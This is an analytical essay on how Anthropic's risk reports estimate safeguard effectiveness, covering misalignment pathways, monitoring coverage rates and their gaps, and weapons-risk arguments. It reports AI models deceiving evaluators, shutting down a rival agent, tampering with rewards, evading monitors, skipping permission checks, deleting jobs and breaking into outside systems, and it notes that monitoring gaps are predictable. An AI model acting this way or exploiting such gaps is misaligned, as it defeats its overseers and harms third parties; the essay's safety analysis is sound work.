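# How estimates of safeguard effectiveness shape catastrophic-risk assessments of frontier AI

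## Why does a risk assessment need to say how well safeguards work?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. The few companies that build them include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and several publish assessments of whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing such dangers, uses "catastrophic risk" only for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. These assessments repeatedly consider misuse, where a person uses a model to help with, say, a biological weapon, and misalignment, where the model itself acts against its developers' intentions.

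Developers use safeguards, also called mitigations, to reduce the chance or severity of harm from their models. When a developer concludes that a capable model poses little risk, it relies partly on a judgement about how much harm the safeguards will prevent. Developers rarely express this judgement as a number, and readers can easily overlook it.

### Risk before and after safeguards

Risk here means expected harm: the probability of a bad event multiplied by the harm it would do. Inherent risk is the expected harm before anyone counts the safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. One formula connects them:

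residual risk = p × H × u

The first factor, p, is the probability that the harmful event would occur over some period without safeguards, and H is the harm it would then do. Inherent risk is p × H. The last factor, u, is the unmitigated fraction, the share of the expected harm that would still occur with the safeguards at their actual effectiveness. It is 1 if the safeguards are useless and 0 if they are perfect, and mitigation effectiveness is 1 − u.

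Suppose, as an invented example, that an unguarded model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of bringing about an attack that would kill 100,000 people. The inherent risk is 100 expected deaths a year. If safeguards prevent 95% of that harm, the share that remains, u, is 0.05, and the residual risk is 5 expected deaths a year. If they prevent only 80%, u is 0.2 and the residual risk is 20. A developer that estimated 95% when the true figure was 80% would understate the residual risk by a factor of four, even though both figures sound good.

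Because u is a share of expected *harm*, it covers both attacks that the safeguards stop outright and attacks that go ahead but do less damage. Each safeguard should enter the formula only once. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests can be counted as lowering either p or u, but an analyst who counts it in both reduces the estimated risk twice for a single safeguard.

The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is built on the same three factors. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts this factoring but calls it an accounting identity. That is fair, because the formula is true by definition and contains no evidence about any model. It shows where an estimate is needed.

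### Where the safeguards act

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) accompanied the launch of the model Claude Opus 4 and describes most of the measures in use against misuse. (AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a stricter tier of protection than the ASL-2 tier that covered the company's earlier models.) With the measures against misalignment added, the main kinds are these:

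- Access controls act before an attempt. The developer decides who may use a model and on what terms; Anthropic, for instance, vets organisations before it exempts them from certain blocks.
- Security of the model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, also acts before an attempt. A thief who runs stolen weights on his own machines leaves most of the other safeguards behind.
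- Red-teaming and bug bounties act before an attempt too. Testers look for jailbreaks, techniques that bypass a model's protections, so that the developer can close them before an attacker finds them.
- Refusal training acts during an attempt: the model itself declines the request.
- Classifier guards act during an attempt. These are separate models that read inputs and outputs in real time and block dangerous content.
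- Sandboxing and code review act while an AI system does its own work. They limit what it can reach and put a check between the code it writes and the systems that would run it.
- Offline monitoring acts after the exchange. It can afford slower and more thorough analysis than a real-time guard, but it cannot step in on the spot.
- Incident response acts after detection. The developer repairs the weakness and limits further damage; in 2025 Anthropic aimed to reinforce its classifiers against a newly found jailbreak within days to weeks.

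The timing matters for u because a measure that works after detection can only prevent harm that has not happened yet. How much harm remains depends on the threat. The experts Anthropic consulted thought a model would contribute to weapons risk mostly by helping with long processes that need repeated interactions. If so, a response that takes a week may still prevent much of the harm. The same response may prevent very little if a model copies its own weights to an outside server.

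### Two ways to argue that risk is low

A developer can make a capability argument, that the model is unable to do the harmful thing or to help anyone much in doing it. Then p × H is small and u hardly matters. Alternatively, the developer can make a safeguard argument, granting that the model may be dangerous but arguing that the safeguards would stop most of the harm, so that u is small. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included both: a model could be deployed if its capabilities were far enough from a danger threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place.

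(Misalignment allows for a further argument, that the model could commit sabotage but has no disposition to. This too keeps p low. It is not much help with misuse, where a human being supplies the intent.)

It is easier to rely on the argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability than on the argument that its safeguards work. A model that lacks the knowledge to design a pathogen lacks it in every product and for every user, however it is prompted. But a safeguard protects only where someone has switched it on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's blocking classifiers were absent from contractors' traffic for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026.

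But the capability argument gets weaker as models improve. When a model fails a test of dangerous knowledge by a wide margin, the developer has good evidence that it could not do actual weapons work. Once a model passes, the developer no longer has that evidence. Passing still does not show that the model could do the work, because weapons work involves a great deal that a test leaves out. In early 2025, for example, Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be sufficiently far below its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A few months later it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, so it switched them on as a precaution, without having established that they were necessary. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a different threshold, for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling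 it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company liked (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February shows both arguments at work on Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

| Threat | Anthropic's view of the model | Mitigations listed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by the model | No dangerous coherent goals; deception too weak to invalidate the evidence | Internal monitoring, security controls, alignment audits | Very low but not negligible |
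| Automated research and development | Far from able to automate the work fully | Monitoring of research capabilities, assessment for dangerous goals | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | High levels of relevant knowledge | Classifier guards, repair of jailbreaks, vetting of exempt users, security of the weights, and others | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Not yet able to give uplift to well-resourced actors | Monitoring of capabilities | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

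For known types of weapon, the assessment relies mainly on safeguards, since Anthropic concedes that the model has the knowledge. For novel weapons, it relies almost wholly on the model's lack of capability. "Monitoring of capabilities" can show when that argument no longer holds, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the model to build a weapon. The novel-weapons row also has the worst rating of the four. This is only weak evidence, because the harm in question is far larger and Anthropic calls the threat inherently uncertain, but the model's lack of capability evidently did not lead the company to a more confident verdict.

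Anthropic's policy now includes this shift. For misalignment, a developer's case for safety may at first be simple and rely on the limits of what models can do. As the risk gets harder to rule out, the case should draw on some combination of restrictions on the models, monitoring, tests of their ability to commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence about their dispositions. In the formula, once nobody can confidently set an upper limit on p × H, a claim that residual risk is low has to rest on the estimate of u.

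### The documents

Estimates of safeguard effectiveness appear in several types of document. A system card is released with a new model and mainly describes what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. A safeguards report describes the protective measures and argues that they meet some standard. For the 2025 ASL-3 report, the standard was that the protections be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. Of the three, only a risk report has to conclude how much risk remains, based on capabilities, threats and mitigations together.

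Anthropic adopted this last type gradually. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) assessed the danger of sabotage as of summer 2025, and a similar report on Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Later that month, Anthropic replaced its scaling policy with version 3.0, which required Risk Reports. Under the current version, the company publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers all of its publicly deployed models and certain internal ones, lists the mitigations "along with discussion of their effectiveness", and analyses the risk that remains despite them.

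This changed how estimates of effectiveness are used. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a threshold required a set tier of safeguards, and the question was whether Anthropic had met that tier's requirements. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research institute, notes that the company had also committed to pausing development if it could not put the required mitigations in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment, and GovAI treats the Risk Reports as part of what Anthropic offered to compensate. Weak safeguards now raise the residual risk in an overall assessment, which Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer weigh against the benefits of going ahead. Whether the benefits justify the risk is arguably a better question than whether a list of measures is complete, but the answer is harder for an outsider to check because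 it depends on a judgement about u that the old policy never required anyone to state.

Outside reviews are another type of document. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one chapter of the August report for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

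### Marginal and absolute risk

Even with p, H and u settled, one can ask about the risk from a single company or from the industry. In the February report Anthropic addresses both. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. Absolute risk is the level the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. (In its policy the company also uses "absolute" for the risk that its own mitigations leave over, which is residual risk in the sense above.)

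Safeguards count differently in marginal and absolute risk assessments. If one company's classifiers turn an attacker away and he gets the same help from a rival's equally capable, unguarded model, the classifiers have prevented almost nothing. By the same reasoning, a company with poor safeguards can truthfully report a low marginal risk, because the harm would have happened without its model. An absolute assessment assumes that every developer has the same safeguards, so the attacker cannot turn to a less guarded model, and the value of u counts in full.

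A marginal argument is therefore convenient for a developer with weak safeguards, and Anthropic has set some conditions on using one. The company commits to acknowledging significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is limited. If industry-wide risk is high and a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

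### Verdicts in words

An input to a risk assessment is load-bearing if a plausible change in it would change the verdict. The invented model has an inherent risk of 100 expected deaths a year. If "very low" means fewer than 10, the model qualifies when u is 0.05, because the residual risk is 5, but not when u is 0.2, because the residual risk is 20. If experts could reasonably hold either value, u is load-bearing. A weaker model with an inherent risk of 4 would qualify even if its safeguards did nothing, so the estimate of their effectiveness would not affect the verdict. Sensitivity calculations, which vary one input and recalculate the result, can distinguish these two cases.

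Applying such a test to a real verdict requires knowing where "very low" ends, and developers mostly don't say. Anthropic says on its policy page that its Risk Reports "quantify risk", but it expresses both the ratings and the steps that lead to them in words. In the August report, it argues that one kind of misalignment is "very unlikely" and that the harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic does use numbers for the size of the harm. In February, it gave a proportional increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of the sabotage it worries about, but it gave no comparable figure for the boundaries between ratings.

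Ratings such as "very low" are hard to compare even with each other. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from its model Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the rating stayed the same although the estimated risk had risen. In August the rating rose from "very low" to "low". According to thezvi, Anthropic held that its arguments supported "very low" but chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. A rating can therefore change because the estimated harm has grown or because the developer trusts its estimate less. An outsider who doubts the safeguards can calculate how much a larger u would multiply the expected harm, but can't tell whether that would make the rating worse than "low", because Anthropic has not published where that boundary lies.

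## How does Anthropic's misalignment assessment use the unmitigated fraction?

In its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic argues more formally about misalignment than about automated research or chemical and biological weapons. It starts from a single total, splits it by type of misalignment, and applies the formula p × H × u to each type. The misalignment chapter mainly covers Anthropic's two most capable models as of 15 July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company does not intend to release Model 2, so the risk from that model comes mostly from its use inside Anthropic.

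### What counts as misalignment risk

The danger Anthropic has in mind is a model that has powerful access inside an organisation and uses it to tamper with systems or decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Altering the results of safety research would be an example. Anthropic considers eight pathways:

1. Diffuse sandbagging, where the model holds back effort across a broad range of safety research.
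2. Targeted undermining of particular safety research.
3. Backdoors in code that would help future misaligned models.
4. Poisoning of the data that will train future models.
5. Self-exfiltration, where the model copies its own weights to outside computers and runs there autonomously.
6. A persistent rogue deployment, where the model keeps running inside the company outside its control.
7. Undermining of research at other well-resourced AI developers.
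8. Undermining of decisions within major governments.

Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a single computation in a given context. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (the company's public statement of how its models should behave). A computation can be misaligned even if nobody can observe it. Honest mistakes and sloppy code don't count as misalignment.

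thezvi thinks this leaves out too much. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and he argues that most of the damage in that affair was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. Harm of that sort may fall outside the definition, and then it never enters the calculation at all, however good or bad the safeguards are.

### From one total to nine factors

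The total, R, is the expected "unmitigated" catastrophic harm from misaligned computations. The word is a little treacherous. It means the harm that mitigations fail to prevent, so R is residual risk. Anthropic first splits it by origin and route:

R = R(covered) + R(uncovered) + R(engineered)

Covered risk comes from misalignment that emerges without anyone intending it and does harm through one of the eight pathways. Uncovered risk comes from the same kind of misalignment doing harm by some other route. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI system introduced on purpose.

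Anthropic then splits the covered risk again:

R(covered) = R(known) + R(unknown pervasive) + R(unknown context-dependent)

Misalignment is known if there is reason to think it exists in the form and degree being considered. Unknown misalignment is included in the sum if it is severe, meaning that it could contribute to one of the pathways. It is pervasive if it appears over a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. The sum has one term each for known, pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. Each term is a product p × H × u, and Anthropic rates the nine factors in words.

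| Type of misalignment | Probability (p) | Harm if it occurs (H) | Unmitigated fraction (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low: harm "likely to be mitigated" (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low: harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated" (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when taken together with the harm (Claim 4) | Low when taken together with the probability (Claim 4) | Low: harm "likely to be mitigated" (Claim 5) |

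The unmitigated fraction matters more in some rows than in others. For known misalignment, the probability can't make the term small because the misalignment has already occurred, so the term is small only if the harm is small or the safeguards prevent most of it. For pervasive misalignment, the argument relies mainly on such misalignment being unlikely, and the safeguards add only weak protection. For context-dependent misalignment, every factor reduces the term somewhat, but none reduces it very much.

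As an invented example, suppose known misalignment is certain, would do 10 units of harm and has a u of 0.1, so it contributes 1 unit to the total. Pervasive misalignment has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a harm of 10,000 units and a u of 0.5, so it contributes 5. Context-dependent misalignment has a probability of 1 in 20, a harm of 400 units and a u of 0.1, so it contributes 2. Pervasive misalignment is the least likely of the three but accounts for more than half of the total of 8. If its harm were 1,000 units instead, it would contribute only 0.5. The total can therefore depend heavily on the harm from pervasive misalignment, which is the one factor that Anthropic leaves unrated.

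### Why so much depends on covert capabilities

Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and mitigate their behaviour. If a model lacks these capabilities, misalignment would probably leave traces, so the fact that nobody has found any is good evidence that the model is not badly misaligned. This claim isn't a rating of any of the nine factors.

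How good depends on how often a misaligned model would escape notice. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that it would leave a visible trace nine times out of ten. A clean record then cuts the odds that the model is misaligned by a factor of ten. If it could hide well enough to leave a trace only one time in ten, the same clean record cuts the odds by a mere tenth. Anthropic's arguments about probability therefore weaken if Claim 1 is false. So do its arguments about u, because a model that can deceive testers can presumably also get past the monitors that are supposed to catch it in use. (This makes p and u dependent on each other, which the plain product does not display.)

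The evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests in which, according to thezvi, Anthropic found the models poor at reasoning opaquely, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving selectively. He thinks the claim is probably true for now but puts less weight on these results, because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and underperform in it. He also points out that the approach assumes overseers can read the model's reasoning, and asks what happens where they don't, or where the model can tell that they don't.

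Anthropic concedes much of this. The first limitation it lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and it accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 failed.

### The claims about probability and harm

Claim 2 concerns misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, of which there is plenty. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Mythos 5 misled evaluators and users about the quality of its work and tried to get round the restrictions of test environments. In an experiment where several agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, it shut down a rival. Anthropic argues that such behaviour is worrying but serves the assigned task rather than some further goal, and that the company has seen no evidence of covert misalignment. It makes an exception for sandbagging, which is inherently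 hard to detect.

Anthropic gives four arguments for Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The first is that it trained earlier models in similar ways and never found such misalignment in them. This argument depends most clearly on Claim 1, because it assumes Anthropic would have noticed the misalignment. The second draws on experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned. The resulting behaviour was conspicuous, and the company doubts that ordinary training would produce anything on that scale, though it has been less confident of this since the Hugging Face attack. The third is that training is unlikely to have produced misalignment that stayed hidden until deployment. The fourth is that Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits of the model's behaviour, would have found pervasive misalignment.

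One of the deliberate experiments is less reassuring about *context-dependent* misalignment. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments where they knew it could cheat to obtain its reward. The model then carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in simulations, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. They found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage, and the model remained aligned when it was not pursuing reward. In the version of the experiment that thezvi takes from the Risk Report, the model cheated significantly less on impossible coding tasks when the prompt said they were a test for cheating, so testing with that prompt alone would have understated its tendency to cheat.

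Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5 review the misalignment chapter, with access to a large part of the company's internal messages, documents and source code. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the model took 24 minutes and judged the chapter an honest and broadly faithful account of what the company believes. But it found one passage too reassuring, because a mechanism meant to keep certain data out of training had repeatedly failed to exclude a body of alignment research. This matters for the alignment assessment because a model trained on that research may have learned what the testers look for.

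For Claim 4, on context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic offers parallel arguments but says it is less confident in them. It also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, and that current models are not capable enough. thezvi agrees with the conclusion but finds the support thin, mostly an appeal to experience. He also doubts that the category is as reassuring as it looks, because misalignment that is rare across all inputs could still occur where it does the most damage, such as when a model is confident that nobody is testing it or has enough leverage to gain a lot.

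### How Claim 5 argues that harm would be prevented

Claim 5 is Anthropic's main estimate of u. Anthropic divides it into four parts, and the first covers reversible threats from use inside the company, apart from diffuse sandbagging. The argument has four steps:

1. A model that set out to do such harm would probably make many attempts.
2. Many of those attempts would fall on monitored surfaces, the parts of its activity that monitors examine.
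3. Monitors and human reviewers would probably detect at least one.
4. Having detected one, Anthropic would probably prevent most of the harm.

The appeal of this argument is that the monitoring need not be very good. If each attempt has a chance c of falling under a monitor, and the monitor and reviewers recognise it with a chance d, the probability of catching at least one attempt out of n is

1 − (1 − c × d)ⁿ

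provided that the attempts are independent of each other. Even a modest c × d gives near-certain detection when n is large enough.

Actual coverage varies widely by type of traffic. One of Anthropic's monitors reads only what the model writes. It covers all extended reasoning from the most common agent scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) and a 5% sample of other extended reasoning that involves tools. A second monitor also reads the prompts. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists this monitor's sampling rates as 25% for potentially impactful tool use in common coding scaffolds, 0.2% for other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% for everything else, though the post is inconsistent about these rates. The figures below use two of the rates and assume, generously, that the second monitor recognises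 every bad attempt it reads.

| Attempts | Chance of sampling at least one, at 25% | Chance of sampling at least one, at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 94% | 2% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 18% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 86% |

So the argument is strong for a model that misbehaves often in ordinary coding work, but much weaker for one that misbehaves ten times outside that work.

The argument is weaker still if the model can choose where to act. Anthropic admits that an AI with enough situational awareness could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the most important weaknesses, neither mentioned these. That is mildly reassuring, but a model that intended to use a weakness would have reason not to mention it, so the reassurance relies on Claim 1, like much else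 in the assessment.

The second step failed in an incident described in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. An employee whose AI use was not covered by automated monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to launch sub-agents that skipped permission checks and were also unmonitored. One sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic learned of the problem. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass, though offline monitoring still misses some employees and some use of sensitive clusters.

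thezvi questions the third step. Anthropic already sees and tolerates a fair amount of misaligned behaviour, and the early signs of something dangerous might look much the same. Then the monitors could flag an attempt, a person could read it, and nobody would realise what it was.

There is less to examine in the fourth step. Anthropic writes of backdoors in code that "such mitigation should be possible" and that it would invest the necessary resources if required. That may well be true, but a safeguard does not lower u until it is built, and thezvi reasonably asks for a commitment specifying when the work becomes necessary and what it would consist of.

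Anthropic treats diffuse sandbagging separately because each instance looks like mediocre work. It argues that such sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that the company could catch it. thezvi accepts that deliberate sandbagging would be discovered over time, but does not accept this for sandbagging that stems from a lack of motivation. He says this kind clearly exists to some extent, but doubts that its effects are serious yet. Anthropic was more cautious in October, when it filed to sell shares to the public. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company stated in the filing that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may fail to detect subtle or diffuse misbehaviour.

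Irreversible threats need an additional argument. If the first success is final, there may be no repeated attempts that give Anthropic a chance to catch the model, so the first row of the table is the relevant one. Anthropic considers self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment the likely routes and argues that it would probably mitigate both before they caused catastrophic harm. Safeguards that act beforehand matter most here, such as sandboxes, blocking classifiers, code review and weight security. Weight security includes limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic designed its weight security to protect against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and explicitly not against sophisticated insiders. A capable model working on the company's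 own systems arguably resembles an insider more than an outside attacker. thezvi is unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future self-exfiltration and sees no reason to presume that an escaped Model 2 would do little harm.

The last part of Claim 5 covers use by customers. Anthropic calls harm from customer use "somewhat likely to be mitigated", the same phrase it uses in Claim 6, and relies more on the view that such harm is unlikely compared with harm from internal use. The single "low" for u in two rows of the nine-factor table therefore combines quite different estimates, of which the best supported is the one for frequent, reversible misbehaviour inside the company.

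### The weaker claims

Anthropic makes a weaker claim about pervasive misalignment, that the harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated (Claim 6). It treats this as a worst case and considers the low probability of such misalignment more important than the company's ability to respond. thezvi rejects even this weaker claim, arguing that misalignment so broad could exist only if the monitoring had already missed it.

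Claims 7 and 8 cover the two parts of the total outside the nine factors. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that the eight pathways leave little out. The evidence is essentially that Anthropic thought carefully and found nothing else as important. thezvi replies that once you have prepared for every danger on a list, the list is a poor guide to the dangers left off it. Claim 8 is that engineered misalignment poses a low risk, because a backdoor that evades detection is hard to insert and few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe. thezvi objects that someone who doesn't want a catastrophe could still insert a flaw for a limited purpose and get a much worse result than they intended.

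### The earlier sabotage arguments

Anthropic used a different form of argument in its first assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic began with general evidence about what the model could do and was inclined to do. It argued that this evidence gave strong reassurance against any pathway that required long, reliable and undetected work, and less reassurance against other pathways. It then assessed the mitigating factors for each of nine pathways.

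The February 2026 assessments had the same structure. Anthropic argued first from prior expectations (experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model even on purpose) and then from the alignment assessment. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 made a third claim, that the model could not undermine that assessment. Claim 1 of the August report broadens this claim to all of the oversight on which the company relies. After making these arguments in February, Anthropic again rated the mitigating factors for each pathway.

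The older form has the advantage of showing which safeguard addresses which danger, so a strong defence against stolen weights is not counted as protection against poisoned data. But it has no separate term for the share of harm that the safeguards would not prevent. The August report includes this unmitigated fraction, u, but groups harm by type of misalignment, so a single value of u must cover routes as different as sandbagging and self-exfiltration. Anthropic recovers some of the lost detail in the parts of Claim 5 and in a later set of assessments for each pathway.

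Between the two Risk Reports, Anthropic also published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, the company clarified that its red-teaming had tested one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. This makes a considerable difference to an estimate of u.

### The incidents behind the move to "low"

Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August. The main one took place at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5's normal safeguards were removed, and internet access was provided deliberately. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions,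 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent looked for an open-source software project to compromise and picked the wrong one. It registered accounts through the anonymity network Tor, proposed a genuine bug fix with a malicious program hidden inside, and used a second account to fake approval of the change. The deception targeted outsiders, not Anthropic's oversight, so it does not refute Claim 1, but it is in tension with the finding that models are poor at disguising their actions. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published the rating.

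The other incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations that an outside partner had built for Anthropic. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. After the Hugging Face attack Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have had such access, and on 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. (That figure is the number of runs reviewed. The number of break-ins is far smaller.)

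Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the review missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other case of similar or worse severity. Less severe cases did emerge. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes an October report in which Anthropic disclosed, among other things, that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved killing, though the message ended up as spam.

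The implications of these events for the factors are open to dispute, but they are fairly weak evidence about the models' goals. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic found no sign that the models in the four break-ins had pursued aims beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a critic's complaint that the company went further in a letter to Congress, which it later walked back, by calling the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". A misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they carried on once they were there.

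The incidents are more damaging as evidence about u. The sessions were long, with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and in one a model obtained administrator access, collected further credentials and read somebody's personal information. Nobody at Anthropic noticed at the time, and the January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months. thezvi asks Anthropic, whose case rests on noticing, "are you sure you would notice?" *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* places the incidents on the surface that the monitors sampled at only 0.2%, so they are weak evidence about detection where coverage is dense. This defence can hardly apply to the British tests, which the institute ran itself. The incidents also still count against the second step of Claim 5, which is that enough of the bad behaviour will happen where coverage is dense.

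None of this changed the rating through the formula, since Anthropic chose "low" as a precaution. thezvi considers "low" the lowest rating the argument allows, because Claim 8 already rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low, and a sum of risks cannot be smaller than one of its parts. The "low" in Claim 8 may be an upper limit, with the true risk below it, but there is no way to settle this with verbal ratings. thezvi leans towards "medium".

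### What the factorisation is good for

thezvi extends his complaint about an accounting identity to the split by type. Every misalignment is either known or unknown and either pervasive or context-dependent, so the terms are bound to add up. The difficulty is that nobody knows how to measure these quantities or to sum the harm over individual computations. Anthropic estimates them from experience and judgement, and it could have reached "very low" by the same means without any algebra. METR's reviewers seem to have had a related worry: thezvi summarises them as questioning the report's methodology while agreeing that the risk is low.

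These points are right, but the identity still helps show where people disagree. thezvi accepts Claim 3 and rejects Claim 6, so he and Anthropic disagree about how much harm the company could stop in the worst case, but hardly at all about how likely that case is. A verdict of "low" alone would not show this. The factorisation also shows that the harm from pervasive misalignment has no rating, and that safeguards matter most for known misalignment, because nobody can still argue that the behaviour won't occur. Residual risk is then low only if u is low or the harm stays small, which becomes harder to maintain as models grow more capable.

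## How do safeguards enter the assessment of biological and chemical weapons risk?

The weapons chapters of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report do not treat the unmitigated fraction as a separate factor, so readers have to infer how much harm the company expects its safeguards to prevent. The most detailed argument in these chapters is about the risk from known weapons, which is the risk that an individual or small group with modest resources makes an existing biological or chemical agent with a model's help.

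Anthropic concentrates on biological agents that could start a pandemic. It expects a chemical attacker would need many smaller attacks to do catastrophic harm, which would give others a chance to notice in time. It sets radiological and nuclear weapons aside for now because access to materials limits attackers who want them more than knowledge does.

### Weak models and guarded models

In February Anthropic relied on the capability argument for its ASL-2 models and on the safeguard argument for its ASL-3 models.

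| | ASL-2 models | ASL-3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Why Anthropic considers the risk low | The model would give an attacker little help, even with full access | The safeguards make sustained dangerous help hard to get |
| Main safeguards | Refusal training, usage policies, channels for reporting dangerous outputs | Classifier guards, vetting of exempt users, a bug bounty, searches for jailbreaks in circulation, stronger security of the weights |
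| Dependence on u | Slight: the verdict should survive even if u is 1 | Heavy: without safeguards, Anthropic expects a very significant threat |
| What would undermine the argument | Evidence that the model helps more than tests suggest | Evidence that attackers can get past the safeguards for long enough |

The best evidence for treating the two groups differently is a controlled trial. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used the internet, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the control group an average score of 25%, compared with 42% for users of Sonnet 4 and 63% for users of the more capable Opus 4. The uplift over the control group was 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4, both below the ASL-3 threshold of 2.8.

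Opus 4 was also below the threshold. But its score had a margin of 13 points either way, and if we treat the control score as exact, the true uplift could be anywhere from about 2 to 3 times. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.1 times, which is entirely below the threshold. Anthropic's decision to guard Opus 4 but not Sonnet 4 looks reasonable on these figures. The gap was smaller on one long virology task, where the best ASL-2 model scored 0.76 against a threshold of 0.8.

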